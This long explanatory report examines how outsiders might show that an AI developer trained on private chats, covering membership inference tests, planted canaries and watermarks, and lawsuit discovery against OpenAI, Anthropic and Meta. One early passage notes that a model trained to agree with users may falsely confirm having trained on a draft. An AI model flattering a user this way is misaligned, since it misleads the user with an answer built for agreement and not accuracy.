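When OpenAI announced the disputed result, neither man could have run even the ordinary test on the model behind it, because both models were still internal. If Buckmaster and Alpöge compare the published proofs with their drafts, the Lean code may be the best place to look, because it contains many arbitrary choices, such as the names of intermediate results and their order. A long run of identical choices would be textual evidence, which ideas seldom leave. But OpenAI used its own model to write its Lean proof, and if the pair also used one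 of the company's models for theirs, the two files could share naming habits without either having influenced the other.

### Asking the model

The easiest test is to paste the draft into the chatbot and ask, "Were you trained on this?" The answer is not evidence either way, because the model has no list of its training files to consult. It produces a likely reply based on its training and the conversation, including the draft itself and the suspicion in the question. A model trained to agree with users may say yes for that reason alone. A reply that the company never trains on private chats may simply repeat the company's public statements, and a model with web search may repeat a news story about the dispute.

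A model could still have some faint knowledge of what it was trained on, but that knowledge would have to show up in a comparison. Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages that were in its training data and passages that were not. It succeeded equally often with both, so its success on a passage was no evidence that it had trained on that passage. Keller could ask her question many times about both the old draft and a paragraph she wrote that morning. If the model says yes equally often for both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer's odds don't change. If it quotes a later page of the draft that she has not shown it, that quotation is an extraction, and she should check it like any other.

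## Statistical tests and planted markers

Training on a passage usually makes a model slightly better at predicting it, even if the model never reproduces a line of it. Membership inference is a statistical test for that improvement. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether someone who can query a model can tell if a given record was in its training data, which is still how researchers frame the problem. They tested models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, on data that included hospital discharge records, and found that a model's outputs can reveal whether a record was used in training. Those models only sorted records into categories, and language models have proved harder to test. Keller, the invented mathematician, would also have to show how often the test wrongly implicates a developer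 that did not train on the material.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A tester starts with the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts it:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens, as in an extraction test. The loss is 0.69 if every token gets a 50% chance and 1.39 if every token gets 25%. A low loss is weak evidence of training by itself, because any good model predicts a polite email well and an original proof badly, whether or not it trained on them.

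The tester therefore needs a comparison. The strongest tests use reference models, which the tester trains on similar data, some with the item and some without. Suppose Keller's paragraph has a loss of 2.1 in the suspect model, between 2.3 and 2.6 in reference models that never had it, and between 2.0 and 2.2 in those that did. The suspect model then looks like one that trained on it. Tests that need less computation compare the paragraph with texts that the model cannot have trained on, or check how far a file-compression program can shrink it, since repetitive text is easy to predict. The tester then sets a threshold and flags every item whose score passes it.

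The true positive rate is the share of items used in training that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of unused items that it flags. A looser threshold raises both, so researchers often report a single figure, the AUC, that covers every threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training item scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

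A test that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the chats it flags. Suppose a developer trained on one chat in every hundred, and a test flags 50% of the used chats and 1% of the unused ones. Of 10,000 chats, 100 went into training, and the test flags 50 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900. Only 50 of the 149 flagged chats, about 34%, were used. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 50. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would multiply them by 500, and the chance that a flagged chat was used would rise to 83%. With a rate of 5%, that chance would be only 9%. An accuser needs a test with a very low false positive rate and must be able to show that the rate is low.

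### Dates that give the answer away

To measure these rates, researchers need texts they know went into training and others they know did not. Developers of closed models publish neither, so many researchers have split texts by date. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, counts Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as training data and articles written after the start of 2023 as unused.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that another group trained a simple classifier on those articles. The classifier only counted words and never queried a language model, yet it picked out 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false positive rate, far better than the best attack on the same benchmark. An article about a 2014 storm differs from one about a 2023 referendum in ways unrelated to training, and a membership test can score well by picking up those differences.

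The problem also affects *DE-COP*, a test that would otherwise suit Keller because it needs only the chatbot's replies. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed models a passage from a book alongside paraphrases and asked which was the original. On models that return only text, the method classified books with 72% average accuracy. But some of the 165 books were published before the models' training cutoffs and others after. Older books have had more time to collect reviews and quotations online, so a model might recognise a passage without having trained on the book itself.

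Keller would have the same problem if she compared the draft she pasted in February with a paragraph she wrote in October, because her notation may have changed and other people may have published on the problem in between. She could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because the size and direction of the error vary between tests. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same benchmark, one in which the texts used in training and the unused texts were closely matched on features such as date and vocabulary, and one in which they were not. The mismatch changed the AUC of individual tests by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of a compression-based test by 0.31.

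### How well the tests work without that help

Wang and colleagues removed the date problem by using open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. The developers had shuffled the data, so the texts just before and just after a given checkpoint are of the same kind, but the model had trained only on the earlier ones by then. Classifiers that never queried the model did no better than guessing on this split, which confirms that the texts alone did not reveal which had been used. None of the six membership tests that Wang and colleagues tried had an AUC significantly above 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

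*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had already reported that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It gave two main reasons. A model that makes few passes over an enormous dataset retains little of any one item. Unused pages also often share whole passages with pages the developer did use, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

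These tests used little computing power, which left open whether a better one would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary web text. They used the likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest known. For each item, it compares the suspect model's loss with the losses of 128 reference models, about half of which were trained on the item.

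The attack clearly beat guessing, but when models went through their data once, as large models commonly do, its AUC stayed below 0.7 and was only 0.55 for the largest model. More passes made training items easier to detect, and ten passes raised the AUC for one model from 0.57 to 0.80. This matters for fine-tuning, which goes through the data repeatedly.

An accuser would bring the attack's most confident predictions to court, and many of those were wrong. Of the 1,000 items the attack ranked as most likely to have been used in training, 713 had been and 287 had not. Half of the items in the experiment were training items, so a place in the top 1,000 multiplies the odds that an item was used by only about 2.5. If a neutral observer initially put the chance that a developer had trained on Keller's draft at 10%, such a ranking would raise it to about 22%. The attack did find traces that extraction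 would miss, since even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

Shi and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark is the most thorough comparison so far. It covers 18 tests and every training stage of the OLMo 2 models, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of them, the comparison with a file-compression program, is among the simplest and oldest. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

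The type of text mattered far more than the training stage. The more effective tests averaged an AUC of 0.86 on purpose-built sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions. On the largest OLMo models, the best tests could identify one of these sets almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues found that repetition did not explain this. For real conversations from the WildChat collection, the average was 0.62 in the fine-tuning data and 0.50, no better than chance, in the preference-tuning data. For mathematical web pages, it was 0.57. Keller's draft is an original argument in ordinary mathematical prose inside a chat, so the tests would probably perform closer to these lower figures than to 0.86 on it.

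### Testing a person instead of a text

Someone like Thom has months of chats to test, not just one text. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models only when the tester presents many documents together. An AUC of 0.6 on a single chat is nearly useless. If the scores follow bell curves and each chat gives independent evidence, averaging 100 such chats would raise the AUC to about 0.99. In practice one person's chats resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller. Averaging also cancels only random errors. If a model predicts Thom's prose unusually well for some other reason, such as having trained on his published papers, all 100 chats will wrongly suggest that it trained on them.

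Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, went further and tested whether a developer had fine-tuned a model on a person's writing without using the training texts at all. They needed only a few fresh samples by the same person. For each of m samples, the attack compares the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it with the probability from a reference model that never trained on the person's data, and averages the results:

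score = (1/m) × [log(p_tuned(x₁) / p_ref(x₁)) + … + log(p_tuned(xₘ) / p_ref(xₘ))]

A score well above zero means fine-tuning made the model better at predicting this person's writing. If the reference model is the same model before fine-tuning, anything it learned in pretraining from Thom's published papers mostly cancels out. The method would also work for a user who deleted her chats, since she can write new samples.

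Kandpal and colleagues tried such a test on comments by 5,194 Reddit users, articles from 2,839 news sites and emails from 136 Enron employees. In some cases it almost perfectly separated the people whose data they had used in training from the others. People with an unusual style were easiest to detect, as were those who had supplied a large share of the data. Even an email signature or a pet phrase repeated across someone's texts made detection much easier.

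The Enron data gives the method an advantage that Keller would not have. Kandpal and colleagues show that, for idealised models, the average score cannot exceed the person's share of the fine-tuning data multiplied by a measure of how much their writing differs from everyone else's. The average share is about 0.7% with 136 people, but it would be 0.0001%, over 7,000 times smaller, in a commercial fine-tuning set drawn equally from a million users. The near-perfect results on 136 people are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on ChatGPT, although a user whose writing is very unusual might still stand out.

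Newer tests also exploit fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that looks only at tokens the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly, and checks whether that model gives the right token a higher probability than the pretrained model did. The test requires no training, but it does require access to both models. The table shows what each kind of test requires.

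| Test | Needed from the suspect model | What else the tester needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with compressibility | The probability of every token | Nothing | AUC of 0.68 (Shi and colleagues) |
| Small changes to the weights, to see how the loss reacts | The weights | Nothing | No better than chance (Wang and colleagues) |
| Likelihood ratio attack | The probability of every token | 128 reference models | AUC below 0.7 in typical training (Hayes and colleagues) |
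| Probabilities at wrong predictions | The probability of every token | The model before fine-tuning | Stronger than earlier tests on fine-tuned models (Ilić and colleagues) |
| User inference | The probability of every token | A reference model and a few samples of the person's writing | Nearly perfect at times, on small datasets (Kandpal and colleagues) |
| Multiple-choice questions | Text replies | Paraphrases | 72% accuracy, with books split by date (Duarte and colleagues) |

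A chatbot's customer can usually run only the last of these tests. The developer can run them all, but it usually has the training files too, and searching those is a much better test. The statistical methods would be most useful to a developer or court-appointed expert when the files are gone but the checkpoints remain, or when another model has rewritten the chats so thoroughly that a text search finds nothing.

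### Why outsiders cannot measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a much better test would not settle a dispute like Keller's. The test's false positive rate is the probability that it would flag her draft in a model trained without it. To measure that rate, she would have to train the suspect model many times on the same data without her draft. She has neither the data nor the training recipe, and could not afford even one run.

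Testers therefore usually run the test on other texts that the model cannot have used, and count how many the test flags. That gives an error rate across many texts for one model, but Keller needs the rate for one text across many possible models. The two rates can be very different. Suppose that half of all models trained without her draft would predict it well by chance, and none would predict her comparison texts well. If she tested one of the models that predicts the draft well, she would see a low loss on the draft and high losses on the comparison texts, and would conclude that the test never gives false alarms. But the test would wrongly flag half of all models trained without the draft.

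Better comparison texts help only partly. One approach compares texts from just before and just after the training cutoff, so their dates hardly differ, but it can test only material from around that date. Stated cutoffs are also unreliable, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the developer collected a source long before the cutoff, the model cannot have trained on any of the tested texts. If the developer added data after the cutoff, the model may have trained on the texts assumed to be unused.

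Another approach compares how well the model predicts the text with how well it predicts earlier drafts that the author kept private. But people share their best version, and a model may predict polished prose better even if it never trained on that text. Publication makes this worse, because other people then write about the published version online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because so many web pages mention him.

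These tests work better on private material, because people can't quote a draft they have never seen. That advantage ends when the author publishes. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their results on 7 September 2026, so any model that OpenAI trains on later web data may predict their drafts well because it saw the published results. A fair test would need the version of the model that found the proof on 5 September, which only OpenAI can provide.

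A test can also flag the wrong text because it closely resembles one the model trained on. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks frequently made this mistake. They describe an auditor who uses such an attack to convince a judge or jury that a company trained on sensitive data. The company then discredits the auditor by showing how often the test flags similar items that weren't used in training. In Keller's case, the similar text might be a published paper by someone who used the same lemma.

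This argument rules out a defensible error rate, but a strong result from a careful test might still reasonably move a civil judge a little. Keller's expert could not say how much the result should count, and the other side's expert could suggest a false positive rate high enough to make it worthless. Neither could prove the other wrong without the developer's help. For fine-tuning, the developer could supply much of the missing information by repeating that stage several times without Keller's chats, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

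### Drawing a string by lot

Adding something random to the material before anyone trains on it avoids this problem. Suppose Keller writes down 1,000 random strings of equal length, such as "vq7Lx-30pdR", and picks one at random. She puts that string, called a canary, into her draft and keeps the other 999 secret. Someone later measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer never trained on her draft, the canary is no more likely than any other string to rank first, so the chance that it does is one in 1,000.

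More generally, if she counts any place in the top k as a success,

false positive rate ≤ k / number of strings

If a model did not train on the canary, the chance that Keller's string is among its top k is at most k/1,000. However the model ranks the strings, at most k of them can be in its top k places, and Keller's draw was equally likely to pick any string. The proof does not require knowing what the model trained on or what another training run would have produced, because the only chance involved is in Keller's draw.

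The guarantee depends on a few conditions. She must choose the string at random and be able to show later which one she drew and when, for instance by leaving the sealed list with a lawyer. She must report every attempt, because if she planted 20 canaries and mentioned only the one that ranked first, the chance of a false alarm would be about 2%. The canary must also appear only in the private material, because if she or anyone else posted it online, a developer could pick it up from the web without using her chats.

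When these conditions are met, a model ranking the canary first is strong evidence that it trained on Keller's draft. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on the draft would rank the canary first 20% of the time. Ranking it first would then multiply the odds of use by 200, raising a 10% chance to about 96%. Any other result would lower the 10% chance only to about 8%.

Mapmakers and dictionary editors have used a similar trick for much longer, adding invented streets and words to catch people who copied their work. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried it on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted machine-written passages into public-domain books, repeating each up to 1,000 times in its book, and added the books to the model's training data. The table shows the AUC of their best test, which compared the model's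 loss with that of a reference model.

| Length of the trap | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Short traps failed even after many repetitions. The model learned strange passages better than ordinary ones. Even the best result here is weaker than it looks, because a trap with an AUC of 0.75 would land in the top 1% of a ranking only about 8% of the time if the scores follow bell curves. A planted marker can therefore have a very low true positive rate, even though its false positive rate is known exactly.

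Larger models memorise more, which makes detection more likely. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) appended the same random string to many documents and measured how far the model's loss on it fell below its loss on other random strings. The results were clearer with longer strings and with more marked documents, up to about 200. The researchers also tried a marker that human readers cannot see, replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which produce different tokens.

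Wei and colleagues could not plant markers in the training data of a very large model, so they tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on hashes (codes that identify files) that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect hashes that appeared there at least 90 times.

### Copies that survive until training

If a developer picks one chat in a thousand for training, Keller would need to put the canary in about 90,000 chats for 90 copies to reach the training data. Repeating it many times in a single chat could help, if the developer picked that chat and its software did not remove the repeats.

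Deduplication is the best-known threat to traps. Meeus and colleagues note that most developers remove duplicates only when whole documents match, because comparing every passage in terabytes of text takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps that vary slightly from copy to copy, so that software looking for exact repeats should miss them. The paper acknowledges that quality filters might still remove traps, and that a developer could search for them and delete them.

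In a chat, the privacy filter may also remove a random string because it looks like a password or an account number. Markers made of ordinary prose should do better. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts in natural-sounding text and later checks for them with simple questions. The method resists data filtering better and still works on the finished chatbot. It doesn't need access to the chatbot's probabilities, so an ordinary customer could use it.

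Keller might mention fictional software in her drafts, choose its name at random from 1,000 candidates, and later ask the chatbot what the software is called. The rank test is valid for any way of scoring the candidates, including how often the chatbot gives each name. Her co-author would have to tolerate the fictional software, and Keller would need to remove it before publishing.

A canary in Keller's own message would also leave little trace if the developer trained the model to predict only the assistant's replies. She could avoid this by asking the chatbot to repeat the string at the end of each answer. But if another model then rewrote the conversation as a clean question and answer, it would probably drop the string as noise. Because a marker can disappear at so many points, a developer should not treat a test that finds no marker as proof of innocence.

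Planted markers are better suited to groups than to individuals. Suppose a consumer organisation asked 500 volunteers to put the same invented fact into 200 chats each. Even if only one chat in a thousand were used for training, about 100 copies would reach the training set. If half the volunteers switched training off and used a different fact, the organisation could also test the opt-out. Evidence that the model had learned the second fact would be direct evidence that the setting had failed, and stronger than a forum thread about settings switching back on. The organisation would have to keep the chosen facts off the web until the test was over, then publish its plan and the full list of candidate facts.

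### Random strings that were already there

A marker works only if somebody plants it before training, and there is no sign that Buckmaster, Alpöge or Thom did. But some material contains random strings by accident, and these can serve as markers. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The rule that produces each type of string is known, so a tester can generate any number of similar strings after training. If the model trained on the material, it should tend to rank the real strings above the new ones. If it did not, the real strings should be scattered evenly through the rankings.

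Each test used 100 real strings, with 127 generated alternatives for each. On models whose training data is public, the method detected every collection that the developers had used, each time with a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. It raised no false alarms on the few collections that they had not used. The real and generated strings must have exactly the same format, because using capital letters in one set and lower case in the other was enough to produce false positives.

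The method needs the model's probabilities, and it works much better on private code than on private prose. A programmer's repository may contain hundreds of hashes, but Keller's proof probably contains none. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Lean files may contain a few, though some would identify public software libraries that thousands of other projects use. Only strings that exist nowhere else can show that a model trained on a particular private file.

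Mathematical text sometimes contains arbitrary choices, where other options would have worked as well. Rossi and colleagues took 100 school word problems, changed the numbers in each while keeping the arithmetic correct, and checked whether a small model fine-tuned on the originals preferred them. It did, and chance would produce that result about twice in a million. A proof often includes constants that could have had many other values, and Keller could ask an expert with access to the model to test whether it prefers her version to hundreds of others. But she did not pick her constants at random. Mathematicians and models both favour round numbers, so a preference for her 100 over somebody else's 137 would prove nothing. An unusual choice such as 137 would be better evidence, although nobody can put an exact error rate on it without a random draw.

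## What a lawsuit can force into the open

Buckmaster and Thom planted no markers in their work, and no outside test can show whether OpenAI trained on it. A US court can make a company open its files during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other, question its employees under oath and have experts examine its systems. The fullest record of discovery against an AI developer comes from the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which the courts later combined with similar suits by other publishers. The publishers were asking about published articles, but like Keller, the invented mathematician, they needed files that only the developer had.

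### Enough evidence to begin

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the judge assumes the alleged facts are true, ignores bare conclusions, and asks whether what remains makes the claim plausible, which is a lower standard than probable. Judges can pause discovery until they have ruled, so a plaintiff may have to meet this standard with only what she can gather herself. This is where the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe begins.

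If Keller alleged only that she had used ChatGPT and that OpenAI later published a similar proof, a judge would probably dismiss the case. Her case would be stronger if she had a dated export of her chat, a screenshot showing that her training setting was on, the help page where OpenAI says it trains on such chats, and an odd constant that appears in both proofs. But the help page would also support OpenAI's defense, because it suggests that she had agreed to the training. A user who had opted out would have a stronger complaint, but it would be harder to prove, because OpenAI's policy would be a reason to think her chat wasn't used.

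A plaintiff in federal court must also show a real injury. In November 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accused OpenAI of removing copyright information from articles it used for training. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* explains that the sites had not shown specific harm, and Law360 reports that in June 2025 the judge refused to reconsider. Keller would therefore need to say how the training harmed her, such as by depriving her of credit for a theorem she was about to announce.

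Exhibit J to the Times's complaint contains examples of ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. OpenAI has long said that the Times manipulated its prompts to get them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it. Keller should expect similar requests and save every prompt she tries, including the ones that fail.

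### Stopping the deletion

Companies delete data routinely, so the evidence may be gone before anyone sues. American courts require a party to stop deleting data once it knows, or should know, that the data may be relevant to a lawsuit, even one not yet filed. The Times wrote to OpenAI on 23 January 2024, four weeks after suing, to remind it of that duty.

In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting data anyway (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or held with their history turned off, along with nearly all the logs from its API, the service that programmers use. They also say it compressed tens of billions of other chats into a form that nobody could search.

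On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this included chats users had chosen to delete, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand in June. OpenAI says it later restored users' control over their chats. The publishers say it had kept deleting logs in breach of the order, including some that the two sides had already selected as evidence. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) summarises the company's reply, in which it accuses the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case".

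Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies if a party had a duty to preserve the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is necessary to cure the harm, such as barring the party from relying on what is left. If the judge finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information, she may presume that it was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume so, or enter judgment against the party. News Plaintiffs have asked the court to bar OpenAI from using its sample of chats, to treat extensive copying in the chats as established, and to make OpenAI pay some of their costs. Their motion was still pending in September 2026.

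These penalties would not help a user whose chats a developer had deleted on its normal schedule before it had reason to expect a dispute. Buckmaster's public account of 7 September 2026 arguably gave OpenAI a reason. A lawyer's letter naming the accounts, dates and models would leave less room for argument. It should be sent quickly, because the publishers say that OpenAI keeps chats in searchable form for only 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. The accuser also has a duty to preserve evidence. OpenAI complains that the Times deleted records of Times employees' use of OpenAI's models, and it could make the same complaint about a mathematician who cleared his chat history.

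### Searching the training data

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents about the use of Times articles in training or fine-tuning, and for a complete list of the items in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for the models behind ChatGPT. Courts usually issue a protective order that limits who may see such material, often to outside lawyers and experts. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, and Wang approved an inspection in a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI provided.

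The lawyers and their experts flew across the country to use it. They reported nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and on 20 November they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. They said at the time that they had no reason to think it was deliberate. OpenAI blames a change the Times had requested, which it says wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the plaintiffs should not have been saving their work. It says no data was lost and the plaintiffs only had to rerun their searches. Neither side says the erasure affected the training data, so the plaintiffs mainly lost time.

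The publishers now argue that most of that work was unnecessary. A company facing questioning must choose someone to testify for it, and OpenAI chose an employee, Vincent Monaco. After his first deposition, in January 2026, Wang found that he had been badly prepared and that the company's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered a second deposition, which took place in April. From his answers, News Plaintiffs conclude that an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which studied how models reproduce copyrighted text, had given OpenAI tools to search its training data for their articles. By June 2023, they say, it had also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them.

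Outsiders cannot check this because the public version of the motion blacks out most of the testimony, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also notes. OpenAI told the court in February that Giraffe was meant to answer a different question from the publishers', though a closely related one. Wang's findings about the first deposition are firmer than the publishers' account of the second because she made them herself. Still, a company that wants to stop a model from reciting its training data will probably build tools for comparing the model's output with that data. Keller's lawyer should ask for the files, and also ask about those tools and any searches the company has already run.

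The inspection and the later searches helped show whether individual articles were in the training data. PPC Land, a site that covers the advertising industry, reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found only 6.3 million of them in the data. The Times and the Daily News group count an article as copied if at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's version and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

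Keller's draft would probably still pass that test after a light privacy filter. A passage of 200 words contains 198 three-word sequences. If the filter masks ten scattered words, it breaks at most 30 of them, so about 85% or more survive. If it masks fifteen, as few as 77% may survive, and the passage would then fail. A proof rewritten by another model would also fail, so her expert would need a looser test.

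Keller would also have to ask for different data. OpenAI offered the Times pretraining data, where web articles end up, but her chat is more likely to be in the fine-tuning files, a reward model's training data, or text that an older model wrote. If she accepted the same offer, she might search trillions of words without looking in the right place.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted users' chats, because part of their case was that ChatGPT gives readers copies of their articles. They proposed a sample of 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports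 that Stein upheld her rulings the following January.

The first delivery, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool that OpenAI had modified. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". The plaintiffs got a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the end of fact discovery. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats from before it installed a filter against reciting protected text, as well as parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May OpenAI said that the 78 million Giraffe chats had been on the plaintiffs' inspection machine for more than a year, which the plaintiffs had not known.

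The chats contained very little copied text. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert found 24 word-for-word matches in the 20 million chats, or 0.00012%, and the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

The publishers object that OpenAI substituted other chats for about a tenth of those they had selected, which were missing either because OpenAI had deleted them or because of what it called a processing error. The substitutions are unlikely to matter much for this count. Even if the missing chats had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the overall rate would have been only about 0.0002%. The substitutions matter more for the publishers' other complaint, that ChatGPT looks up their articles and repeats them, because the publishers say the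 sample was left with too few of those conversations.

The publishers' experts found millions of articles in OpenAI's training data, but almost no chats that reproduced them. The low rate in the logs is therefore compatible with extensive training. A developer that cited a similar rate to Keller would have told her almost nothing about whether it had trained on her draft.

The lawsuit also let the experts test the models directly. According to OpenAI, they sent more than 250 million prompts and used models that the public cannot reach. They extracted some text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works. In a case like Buckmaster's, an expert with the same access could test the version of the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof, which no outsider can do today.

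Judges also examine the plaintiffs' experts. OpenAI says the publishers cited a key study without disclosing that their lawyers had funded it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026.

### Other people's privacy

The 20 million chats belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew them at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and that the order did not affect business, university or API customers, so only ordinary users lost privacy. If OpenAI had drawn the sample from 40 billion chats, an invented total, any one chat would have had a 0.05% chance of selection, but a user with 1,000 chats would have had a 39% chance that at least one went to the newspapers' lawyers.

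OpenAI removed names and other details first, and it limited the plaintiffs' ability to copy and print the chats. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's objection "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. The plaintiffs could also point to Anthropic, which had offered five million prompts and answers in a case brought by music publishers, without first filtering them for relevance. Stein thought users' privacy interest was weaker than in a wiretap case, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

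Stein's reasoning seems a little too hasty. People who type a medical question into a chatbot have chosen to share it with the company, not with a newspaper's experts, and a story about an illness can identify someone even without a name. But OpenAI is in a weak position to object, since under Project Lily it was hiring contractors to read users' chats for its own purposes. The publishers also had a good reason to want chats that did not mention them, because they were arguing about how often ChatGPT copies, and nobody can calculate a rate from the matches alone.

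Keller does not need a rate, so a court could order a sealed search for her sentences, which an outside examiner could run without reading other people's conversations. If the search found any, the dispute would turn to how they got there, and the court could still mostly limit itself to her account and her co-author's.

### Download records and internal messages

In authors' lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta, the most embarrassing evidence concerned how the companies had obtained the books. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, starting in early 2021 when one of its founders got the Books3 collection. Alsup held that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

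In *Kadrey v. Meta*, papers the court unsealed in January 2025 include messages in which Meta employees described LibGen, an online library, as a dataset they knew to be pirated. A memo records that the company approved its use after employees escalated the question to "MZ", presumably Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta still won on fair use that June, on a record the judge described as thin, according to PPC Land.

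Download records would not help Keller, because she sent her draft to the developer herself. Internal messages might help her much more, for instance if engineers had discussed collecting difficult mathematical conversations for fine-tuning. Discovery might turn up such a message even after the company had deleted the dataset.

### Lyrics as proof in Munich

German civil procedure has no general equivalent of American discovery, so claimants depend more on evidence they can collect themselves. GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's answers and found the texts too long and complex for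 the match to be a coincidence.

OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns instead of storing texts, and that users are responsible for the answers they ask for. The court disagreed on both points and held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal when issued, so a higher court could still reject that reasoning.

Song lyrics suit this kind of proof unusually well. Many websites repeat them, so a model is likely to memorise them, and a claimant can test for this with only a chatbot and the song's title. A model would probably never reproduce a draft that appeared only once in its training data.

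### Time, money and what stays hidden

How long the plaintiffs needed to get an answer has varied widely.

| Case | Filed | What carried the evidence | First major result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | Internal messages and download records | Meta won on fair use after two years |
| *The New York Times v. OpenAI* | December 2023 | Searches of training data, chat logs and testimony | No ruling on fair use after almost three years |
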